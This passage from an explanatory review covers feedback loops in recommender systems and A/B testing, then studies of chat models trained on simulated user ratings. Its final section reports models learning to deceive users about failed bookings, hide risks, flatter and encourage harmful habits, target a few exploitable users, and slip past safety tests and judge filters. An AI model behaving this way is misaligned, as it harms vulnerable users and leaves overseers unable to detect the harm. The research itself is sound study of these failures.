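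In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues isolate a system's influence on its own inputs by adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The number is unrelated to the article's quality, so if articles with a positive number today tend to get higher predictions tomorrow, the system must be influencing its own inputs.

In the simplest case, increasing today's prediction by ν raises tomorrow's by γ·ν, where γ is now the strength of the feedback and not a discount factor. Engineers can fit a straight line to tomorrow's predictions plotted against the random numbers, and its slope estimates γ, the loop gain for one round.

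The precision depends on the amount of added noise and the number of predictions, n:

standard error of γ = (standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n)

If tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 predictions give an estimate of the gain with a standard error of 0.1. This is barely precise enough to distinguish a gain of 0.8 from a gain of 1.2. Using today's predictions to explain part of the variation in tomorrow's reduces the standard error, and explaining three quarters of the variance halves it.

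Wager and colleagues also extended the method to nonlinear feedback. For example, a search engine might label a result as news once its score passes a threshold. The label brings extra clicks, which raise the score further, so the feedback jumps at the threshold.

The researchers developed the method for a classifier that Google's search engine was already using. In the pilot study, they fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 historical data points and added artificial feedback to the other half. One kind of rule for adding feedback raised an input to the classifier whenever the previous prediction had been positive. The method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, including the jump where predictions became positive, even though the rules didn't follow the equation the method assumes. The pilot shows that engineers could detect feedback of a realistic size, but it didn't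 measure how much feedback the live search engine had.

The method can also miss some kinds of feedback. It compares items that received different random numbers, so it can't detect an effect that all items share, such as a general increase in readers' taste for celebrity news. It also assumes the prediction model is fixed. Retraining changes the predictions for many items at once, so the comparison would miss most of the effect of retraining.

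### Testing recommenders on ordinary and random logs

Researchers usually evaluate a new recommender by hiding part of a log and checking how well the recommender predicts it. If an older recommender chose what users saw, this test may favour recommenders similar to the old one. Researchers can measure the resulting error using logs in which users were shown items at random.

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, used a log from Yahoo's front page, where the site had picked news articles at random. They went through the log one event at a time, keeping an event only if a chosen recommender would have shown the same article, and updated the recommender after each event they kept. The kept events approximate the log that the recommender would have produced, with clicks from real readers.

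They then used each log to train and test new recommenders. The table shows the results for BPR and WARP, two methods that learn to rank clicked articles above others. BPR compares each clicked article with randomly chosen ones, and WARP compares it with articles the model currently ranks too high. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right articles are nearer the top. In the exploration columns, the recommender that collected the log chose articles at random, with higher-ranked ones more likely to be chosen.

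| Recommender that collected the log | BPR | WARP | BPR, with exploration | WARP, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.212 | 0.228 |
| Most popular | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.783 |
| BPR | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| WARP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.583 | 0.584 |

The clearest effect is that, without exploration, scores are more than three times as high on logs from a real recommender as on random logs. One likely reason is that the recommender's logs concentrate on fewer articles, which makes clicks easier to predict. A company that saw a score of 0.85 could badly overestimate how well it understands its readers.

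The evidence on which method is better is much weaker, because all the differences are smaller than the margins of error. WARP leads on random logs and BPR leads on the other three, which suggests that ordinary logs can reverse a comparison. With exploration, WARP regains a tiny lead on two of those three.

Jadidinejad and colleagues treat the lower scores under exploration as a loss of performance. Each log supplies its own test data, so the scores may also be lower because exploration produces a harder and more realistic test. The readers never used the simulated recommenders, so the experiment can't show whether exploration made their experience worse.

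### When a few popular items decide the result

In a later study, *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021), the same researchers found clearer reversals. They compared 104 versions of common recommenders and divided the test data into two groups by how likely the original system had been to show each item. The data didn't include those probabilities, so they estimated them from how often people had interacted with each item.

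On film ratings from MovieLens, BPR had a small but statistically significant lead over a form of matrix factorisation, scoring 0.373 to 0.369. But matrix factorisation did better on 99% of the ratings, by 0.350 to 0.339. BPR led overall because it scored 0.695 to 0.418 on four very popular films. The overall comparison reversed the result in the larger group, as it did with the kidney stone treatments.

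Another dataset, of Yahoo song ratings, made it possible to check which result was right, because some users had also rated ten songs picked at random. BPR led by 0.270 to 0.266 on the ordinary ratings because of five popular songs. A different version of matrix factorisation led on the other 995 songs, and it also led on the random songs, though only by 0.172 to 0.169.

Jadidinejad and colleagues proposed scoring the two groups separately and then averaging the scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each group. To test this, they checked how closely various methods reproduced the ranking of all 104 recommenders on randomly chosen items. Their second dataset came from an experiment in which 290 people rated coats, some of their own choosing and some picked at random. Converted from the rank correlations in the study, the share of pairs that each method put in the right order was roughly:

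| Method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 81% | 60% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 82% | 61% |
| Two groups, averaged | 86% | 64% |
| Less popular items only | 86% | 75% |

Guessing would get 50% right, so the ordinary test was only slightly better than chance for coats. Averaging the two groups helped, but ignoring the most popular items worked at least as well. These figures cover the whole ranking. For songs, averaging was significantly better than the ordinary test for the first five on the list, but not for the first ten or twenty.

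Inverse-propensity weighting did not perform statistically significantly better than the ordinary test. However, the propensities were rough estimates based on popularity and were the same for every user. Poor estimates did help in Schnabel and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured errors in ratings, and a method can reduce such errors without ranking recommenders more accurately. Since popularity is a weak substitute, the study gives companies a reason to log exact propensities when they show an item.

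### Newer data with random exposure

More recent studies can use larger sets of random data, including two from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. KuaiRand includes videos that the app showed to users at random. KuaiRec includes reactions to 3,327 videos from nearly everyone in a subset of users, so a recommender did not determine which reactions are missing.

*Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) explains why its tests use only datasets with random exposure or full observation. Researchers often pick their test data at random from an ordinary log, but this doesn't remove popularity bias. If popular items make up most of the log, they also make up most of the sample.

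Researchers can also use these datasets to train on ordinary data and test on random data, which is closer to what a company would need to do. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) trained recommenders on KuaiRand data from 15 ordinary recommendation policies and tested them on the randomly shown videos. Its method, CaseRec, adds invented examples of what the system might have shown. CaseRec predicted responses to the random videos better than the methods it was compared with, and it recommended a wider range of items. A company might therefore be able to train on its ordinary logs and need random exposure only for a small test set.

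A good score on random videos still covers only one round of the feedback loop. Researchers can't tell from the log whether the app's existing recommender had already changed people's tastes, and nobody in the log has spent months using the new one. Even in KuaiRec, where researchers could replay many rounds using real reactions, a user's reaction to a video would be the same in round 50 as in round 1.

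## What live experiments on platforms show

A live experiment can show how people change over months with a new recommender, if the company keeps them in their assigned groups that long. But most live tests last only days or weeks, and the groups usually share content and training data, which can make a useful damping technique look worse than it is.

### Exploration on a short-video platform

Exploration often looks neutral or even harmful in an ordinary A/B test. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. People in the exploring group see more unproven videos, so they may enjoy their sessions less. If some of those videos turn out to be good, the platform recommends them to both groups, so the control group shares the benefit of exploration without its drawbacks.

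Su and colleagues avoided this by splitting users and videos together. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the videos, while a control group of the same size sees only its own 5%. Because the two shares match, each video gets about as much exploration as it would if the whole platform explored. If 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, they would hardly change it.

The control and exploring groups both used the platform's ordinary recommender, but the exploring group had some slots reserved for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. A video lost access to those slots once it passed a set number of positive interactions. The researchers counted only the interactions it received after that, so the extra displays didn't inflate the result.

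| Positive interactions after losing the reserved slots | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

The increase of about 50% at the highest counts suggests that the ordinary recommender had been failing to promote videos that could become very popular, since these videos had to compete without help after their initial boost. The gap in early successes also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience. Exploration can therefore change what people make as well as the information the system has about it.

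Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week experiment to test whether users are better off when more videos find an audience. They hid a random share of all videos from each user and counted the users who had a satisfying interaction each day, based on predicted answers to a satisfaction survey. Hiding videos reduced this number, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience.

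Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by enlarging the pool of such videos. They draw this conclusion from two experiments that changed the pool in different ways. One hid videos at random, which removed some established favourites, while the other used exploration to add new videos to a catalogue of billions. They note that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

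Another experiment tested exploration's effect on training data more directly. One model was trained only on data from users who were shown exploratory recommendations, and another only on data from users of the ordinary system. Both models then made recommendations without exploration, so they differed only in the data they had learned from. Users were more satisfied with the model that had learned from exploration, and its advantage kept growing over three months. This is good evidence that random exposure improves later rounds of training, although the test doesn't show whether such exposure brings the loop gain below 1.

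Milder exploration had a smaller effect. When the platform added exploration to its ranking through Thompson sampling, without reserving any slots, the number of videos that passed 100 or 1,000 interactions within a week rose by only 5% to 6%. But this version also increased the number of satisfied daily users in an ordinary six-week A/B test, which shows that exploration doesn't always visibly hurt short-term results.

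### When test groups share training data

Sharing training data also distorts comparisons between algorithms that keep learning during a test. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. Both algorithms retrain on the pooled data, so each one's results depend partly on data the other generated. A holdout group that is not shown the new ranking rule's results has the same problem if the company retrains a single model on everyone's clicks.

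A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that, without new training data, an exploring recommender would earn 9 clicks per 100 displays and a greedy one, which always shows what it ranks highest, would earn 10. Data from the exploring recommender is more informative, so either system gains 3 clicks per 100 displays if all its new data comes from that recommender, but only 1 if it all comes from the greedy one.

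| Design | Exploring | Greedy | Exploring recommender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs on the whole platform | 12.0 | 11.0 | +1.0 |
| Half the users each, shared data | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Clusters of users, shared data | 11.8 | 11.2 | +0.6 |

The exploring recommender is better, but the greedy one scores higher in the ordinary test. Both systems gain 2 clicks from the shared data, so the exploring recommender's score doesn't reflect that it produced the more useful half of that data.

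Training each system on separate data stops one from benefiting from the other's exploration, but leaves each with only half as much data. In the example, that hides the exploring recommender's advantage. The problem is worse if the groups differ in size, because the system with fewer users also gets less data. Su and colleagues' test of training data uses this design.

Clustered experiments group users with similar tastes and assign each whole cluster to one algorithm. An algorithm learns most about a football fan from other football fans, so little of the useful data crosses between clusters. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a fifth of this data does. Clustered tests are less precise because a test with 50 clusters has far fewer independent units than one with 50 million users.

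Splitting both users and content isolates the groups most completely, but it leaves each algorithm with less data and fewer items to recommend. If one algorithm benefits more from a large catalogue, the test will be biased against it. The design is still useful for testing exploration, because neither separate training data nor clustering would stop newly successful videos from reaching both groups.

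Brennan and colleagues compared these designs in a simulation based on Chaney and colleagues' model, with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommendation algorithms. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. All three alternatives reduced the bias. In the main comparison, splitting users and content worked best and clustering least well, but the ranking depended on the algorithms and on how strongly users favoured highly placed items.

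### Reweighting the shared data

Another option is to train each algorithm's model on all the data but weight the records differently for each model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes training a classifier to estimate the probability that each record came from the treatment group. For the treatment model, a record's weight is that probability divided by the share of users in the treatment group.

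Suppose each group has half of the users, and the treatment algorithm shows long videos 30% of the time while the control algorithm shows them 10%. A record of a long video then has a 75% chance of coming from the treatment group, so it gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in the treatment model and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in the control model. Long videos make up 20% of the pooled data, and the weights restore their share to 30% for the treatment model and 10% for the control model.

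Si compared this with other methods in 100 simulated tests. Each test used two algorithms that differed in how much they favoured short videos, and estimated the effect on the share of short videos that users saw. Si also ran tests in which both groups used the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

| Training during the test | Average error (points) | Spread between tests (points) | False alarms |
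|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Reweighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Training the algorithms on separate data nearly removed the bias, but 94% of the tests then found a difference between two identical algorithms. The models drifted apart by chance because they trained on different users. The usual standard error accounts for random differences between users but not for this drift, so it was far too small. Reweighting reduced the problem without solving it. A company that uses either method needs a better way to calculate uncertainty, such as running several copies of the same algorithm and measuring how much their results differ.

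Reweighting had a clearer advantage when only a fifth of users were in the treatment group. The average error with separate data grew to −1.9 points, about as large as with shared data, while the error with reweighting stayed at 0.2. Companies often start tests with a small treatment group, so this case is probably more realistic.

### Evidence from a test across countries

Brennan and colleagues also looked for symbiosis bias on a large platform. In a test that assigned algorithms by country, the platform had used an algorithm that promoted recently published content for a quarter of the test. If data from the countries with this algorithm influenced recommendations elsewhere, people in the other countries should also have seen and watched more new content. The effect should have been strongest in countries where people watched much the same content as people in the treated countries.

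The researchers found that engagement with new content rose more in control countries that had a larger overlap with treated ones. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This is evidence against the simple alternative explanation that countries with similar tastes were following the same trend, because that trend should have appeared in the treated countries too.

The study supports the idea that symbiosis bias exists outside simulations, but it can't show how much the bias changed the estimated benefit of the new algorithm. It compared each country before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues caution that this isn't rigorous evidence that better clusters reduce the bias.

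### When the wrong algorithm wins

A company may not need an exact estimate if the test at least identifies the better algorithm. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) studied this problem for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the results. They found that whether a test identifies the better algorithm depends on why the other one is worse.

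Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each once and then always chooses the one with the higher average. There is a 4% chance that the better option fails on its only trial while the worse one succeeds (0.2 × 0.2). The better option's average then stays at zero, and the greedy algorithm never tries it again. From then on, it averages 60 fewer successes per 100 choices than it would with the better option.

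If the greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, it soon learns about its mistake at no cost. Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best option. Over T choices, expected regret grows as follows:

| Algorithm | Running alone | Sharing data with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | In proportion to T | Stays below a fixed limit |
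| Well-tuned exploring | In proportion to log T | At least in proportion to log T |

The greedy algorithm does much worse in the long run when it runs alone, but it does better in a shared test because it learns from the other algorithm's exploration without giving up any reward to explore. More users or a longer test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

The test still ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one explores too much. That algorithm keeps choosing poor options however much data it receives, so sharing data can't hide its weakness. Ordinary A/B tests are therefore reasonably good at detecting too much exploration but bad at detecting too little. A company that relies on them over many releases could gradually remove the random exposure that damps its feedback loop.

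Li and colleagues suggest watching overall performance as a company gradually moves more users to the apparent winner. Performance should improve. If it falls, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration, which becomes scarcer as that algorithm loses users.

The check requires few resources, but it compares results from different periods, so a holiday or a major news event could hide a problem or cause a false warning. Li and colleagues supported it with proofs and simulations of simple algorithms whose options never change in quality. They have not shown how often it would catch a mistake on a real platform.

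### Long-running holdout populations

A holdout population can reveal effects that build up over years if the company keeps it separate for that long. When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old timeline for years, where they saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline.

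The study measured amplification, the percentage by which the ranked timeline increased the chance that a user saw at least one post from a given set. If 10% of the holdout users and 15% of users with the ranked timeline saw at least one of a party's posts, the amplification was 50%. The study covered posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

In six of the countries, the largest mainstream right-wing party received more amplification than its left-wing counterpart. The difference was greatest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany. Contrary to a common belief about ranked feeds, far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones.

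Individual politicians' amplification showed no significant association with their party. This can happen even when one party's total reach grows more than another's, because a party's reach counts each user only once. If politicians in two parties each gain the same number of viewers, the party whose politicians' new viewers overlap less gains more total reach.

The holdout users' timelines used no learned ranking, so shared training data couldn't directly affect what those users saw. But they still followed people with ranked timelines and saw the posts those people shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment changed over the years in response to the experiment.

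The study's comparison of exposure to politics also combines the effect of the current ranking with the effects of any changes in users over the previous four years. People with the ranked timeline might have followed different accounts or developed different interests in that time. Their timelines would then have differed from the holdout group's even with the ranking switched off.

Short experiments mostly measure the immediate effect of a ranking and can't show whether years of it would change people's tastes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a week-long outside audit that restricted people's Twitter/X homepages to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. The assigned timeline affected what people did on the site but had little effect on their opinion of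 it.

Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of ads since 2013. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this holdout group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2022) to study how ads affect the value people get from Facebook. They asked about 53,000 users in 13 countries how much they would have to be paid to give up the site for a month, and gave them real incentives to answer honestly.

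The median value people placed on Facebook was $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them, well within the margin of error. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect. Yet people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A platform that used time spent as its slow outcome measure would have seen a clear loss that did not appear in how much people said they valued the service.

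Both figures come from people who were still using Facebook nine years later. If advertisements had driven away the users who disliked them most, those who remained would be unusually tolerant of advertisements, and the comparison would understate the harm. The two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which suggests that departures did not differ much between them. This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the people who had left.

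### How Google measured changes in its users

Google developed a way to separate the effect of what a system shows people now from the lasting effect of what it showed them before. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) investigated whether people learn to ignore search advertisements after seeing too many poor ones. Running an A/B test for months would not answer this, because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and these variations can be larger than the learning effect.

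Google added a period after the test in which both groups see the same advertisements. Suppose one group sees extra advertisements for three months while the other sees the usual number, and then both groups see the usual number. If the first group now clicks 9.5% of advertisements and the second clicks 10%, the difference must come from what happened during those three months.

This design gives no result until the test is over. To get earlier results, Google also showed the extra advertisements to a new random group of users each day, for that day only. This group saw the same kind of page as the long-term group, but only the long-term group had been seeing such pages for weeks. The difference in their clicks showed how much users' habits had changed by that day.

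Google compared ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click settled at a new level along a nearly exponential curve, as in the equation for a standing push with a loop gain below 1. Each study tested only one change, so the curves describe how users respond to it and don't measure a full loop of user responses and retraining.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that advertisement quality explained much of the change in people's willingness to click, which fell after they saw irrelevant advertisements or ones that led to poor websites and rose after good experiences. Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertisements, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

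Measuring long-term effects can reverse a decision based on short-term results. Suppose extra advertisements increase total clicks by 5% at first, but users later become 8% less willing to click. Total clicks are then 3.4% below their original level (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966). Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. It reported that the change benefited both users and the business.

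The same method could measure how a recommender changes its readers' tastes. A site could show the same front page to people who had used different recommenders for months and compare their clicks. This would reveal a change that can't be detected by reweighting logs, but not whether the change was good for anyone. Readers might click more because they had learned to trust the site or because they had developed a habit they regret.

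The method also has to follow the same users throughout. Google tracked browsers through cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor. People who delete their cookies or stop using the search engine drop out of the comparison, so the results apply only to those who remain. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that these losses are unlikely to explain their findings, because ad quality predicted the changes consistently.

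### Training recommenders for later outcomes

Google used slow measures mainly to choose between versions of its advertising system. More recent work trains recommenders directly on later outcomes, though often not much later. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a recommender that plans ahead with one that chooses the video with the highest immediate reward. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, the planning version increased the number of videos watched by 9% and "long watches" by 16%.

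A long watch meant any watch over ten seconds, and the system planned only within a single session. The result shows that a myopic objective can reduce engagement on a platform even over a few minutes. It doesn't show whether planning ahead improves or harms people's lives over months, which is the main question in the debate about influence.

Pinterest, a site where people save images and ideas, has used longer delays. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender trained to predict whether people will come back to the items they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, these returns rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Returns within a week rose more than same-day returns.

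Returning to a saved recipe is better evidence of its value than saving it. But the recommender was trained to increase these returns, so the rise is mainly evidence that the training worked. To show a wider benefit, Pinterest would need to find an improvement in a measure the recommender was not trained to improve.

A later Pinterest study, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), credits an action for what users do afterwards. One of its main measures, the number of "successful sessions", has a statistically significant correlation with how many days people use the site, but with data from so many users even a weak correlation would be significant. Like any surrogate index, the measure may also predict site use less well once training rewards the behaviour it counts.

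Direct effects on retention tend to be very small. The video company Kuaishou tested a recommender that learns from the long-term relationship between viewers and creators on its short-video feed. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the recommender increased weekly retention by 0.021% in a test on a fifth of the feed's users. The company considers even that a substantial gain because it has so many users.

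Few companies could measure such an effect. If weekly retention were 80%, a relative increase of 0.021% would bring it to 80.017%. Without statistical adjustments to reduce noise, a company would need about 90 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Companies therefore have a strong practical reason to rely on faster measures, despite their weaknesses.

In an earlier test on live streams, the same Kuaishou method increased revenue by 39%. A company could count both results as long-term success, but they are weak evidence that viewers were glad they had watched or spent money. To learn that, the company would have to ask them or find some other measure of their interests.

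*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained on satisfaction questionnaires. In a live test, people watched more and gave more favorable answers to the questionnaires. The paper calls this sustained value, but the test lasted only seven days. The result is useful evidence against a simple trade-off between engagement and satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether users would feel the same after months.

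Average satisfaction can also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose 800 users rate a platform 8 out of 10 and 200 rate it 3, for an average of 7. If 150 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 7.7 although nobody has become more satisfied. Platforms can avoid this error by tracking outcomes for everyone they originally assigned to each group.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a test on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, that compared recommendations designed to keep people on the platform with recommendations designed to produce as many matches as possible. The main outcome was whether people left. The researchers counted someone as having left if they had been active before the test but didn't return during its four weeks. They also tracked whether companies left, since a change that keeps job seekers could drive away employers.

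Retention is an ambiguous outcome measure for a job-matching platform, since a person may leave because the recommendations were useless or because they found a job. It is a better measure for services that people need indefinitely than for those they stop needing once their problem is solved.

### When lower churn leads to fewer users

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, uses a mathematical model to show that a change can reduce churn (the share of users who leave) in an A/B test but still result in fewer users in the long run, even if churn is measured perfectly. This can happen because some kinds of users normally stay much longer than others.

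Suppose 1,000 people join a platform in each period, half of them from a loyal segment and half from a casual one. Loyal users leave more slowly, so they make up most of the population. A new recommender serves the casual users better and the loyal ones slightly worse. With the figures from one of Ma's examples, it reduces casual users' chance of leaving by 25% and raises loyal users' chance by 19%:

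| | Loyal | Casual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users before the change | 5,333 | 1,778 | 7,111 |
| Departures per period before the change | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Departures in the first period after it | 594 | 375 | 969 |
| Users in the long run | 4,491 | 2,370 | 6,862 |

In the A/B test, churn falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Average recommendation quality also rises at first, so the company has two good reasons to launch the change. But the loyal segment eventually shrinks by 842 users, while the casual segment grows by only 593. In Ma's simulation, the total number of users stays above its original level until the seventh period, so even a fairly long test could support the wrong decision.

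In this example, the changing mix of users is enough to cause the error. The example assumes that each segment's response to the recommender stays the same, and it doesn't depend on noise, shared data or a poor survey. Ma's model is deliberately simple and doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. Companies can look for the problem by measuring churn separately for new, casual and long-standing users, then calculating how many of each would remain if those rates continued. This works only if they can identify the relevant groups.

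In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a related method at Huawei. They start groups of users on a treatment at different times to estimate how behaviour changes with longer exposure. They also estimate how much value users will provide before leaving. A treatment can increase engagement in the short term and have no long-term effect on it, yet reduce total value because more people leave, a loss that measures of engagement alone would miss.

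The change in who uses the platform can also feed back into training. In Ma's example, casual users rise from 25% of the population to 35%, so they provide a larger share of the data for the next model. If that model serves casual users even better and loyal users worse, the loyal segment will shrink again. Reweighting the data by the probability that each item was displayed would not correct this, because the missing records belong to people who no longer use the platform.

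A platform can count these departures, but its own data usually doesn't show whether a person who left found something better, gave up on a useful service or was relieved to stop. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people before the experiment begins and keep contacting them after they leave.

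## What training experiments with language models show

Platforms need months to learn how people respond to a retrained recommender. With chat models, researchers can run many rounds of feedback and retraining without involving the public, because another language model can simulate the users. They can also study harmful behaviour that would be unethical to try on real people. But the researchers decide what the simulated users reward, which is a drawback.

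### Repeated training on thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) studied what a chat model learns if its developer keeps training it on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who scored its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the model more likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-up group and less likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-down group. The updated model then talked to new users.

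| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table | Good news, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if they made the risky choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
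| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, apart from some about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed this behaviour.

The training found harmful replies through the ordinary randomness of the model's sampling, without any special search. Sampling sometimes produced a slightly more encouraging or less candid reply, and the ratings then amplified the difference. Random exposure in a recommender can reveal that a rarely shown article is good, but here the problem lay in the users' reactions, so random variation gave the training more chances to find replies that exploited users.

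Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can produce, but not how common the feedback is.

### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which most users rewarded good advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when those few made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

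The exploitable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In further tests, half of the users were exploitable and the researchers varied the clue that identified them. When the only clue was that exploitable users preferred red to blue, the model learned to target users who preferred red faster than it learned to target exploitable users when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When both groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the model could tell them apart only through conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others.

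Such targeting is hard to detect. If a model harms 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as before training.

Ordinary RLHF gives a model less opportunity to target people, because it usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply.

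### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues then mixed two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. The added data did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

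The coverage condition is a likely explanation. If the fixed data had covered the therapy conversations, a 75% share would have cut the loop gain to a quarter under the linear rule. But the safety data did not come from conversations in which a trusting user asks a chatbot therapist for permission to relapse, so the model could learn good behaviour from it and still treat those users differently.

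The result with 2% exploitable users supports this explanation. The other 98% were in the same setting and rewarded good advice, so their conversations resembled the harmful ones far more closely than a general safety dataset does. Their feedback still didn't protect the exploitable users, because the model could tell the two groups apart.

Strong selection may also have contributed. When only the top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, a type of reply can be up to 16 times as common in that group as in the model's overall output. With 75% fixed data, the worst-case gain is roughly 0.25 × 16 = 4, so even well-targeted safety data might have needed to make up more than 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues did not test safety data written for the therapy setting, which would have shown how much coverage mattered.

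### Filtering with a judge model

A developer can also remove harmful conversations before training on the rest. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge and tried four versions:

- The judge simply decided whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful.
- It made the same decision using a written list of principles.
- It rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded every conversation that scored above 2.
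- Its rejected conversations became examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it was clearly the best across the four settings. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. Users would discover a false confirmation when they tried to travel, but a user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

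The filter failed in the booking setting because the judge didn't recognise the subtler behaviour. Poor coverage was not the cause, since the judge examined the conversations in which the problem arose. The judge could also see the tool's error message, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as a form of deception.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering out the worst examples does not change the direction of training, because among the remaining replies, those that go furthest towards what an exploitable user wants still get the highest ratings.

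Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to think before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### Results with newer models

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two somewhat newer models of similar size to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each task, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and training favoured the version that most of them preferred. In the results below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the texts for problems:

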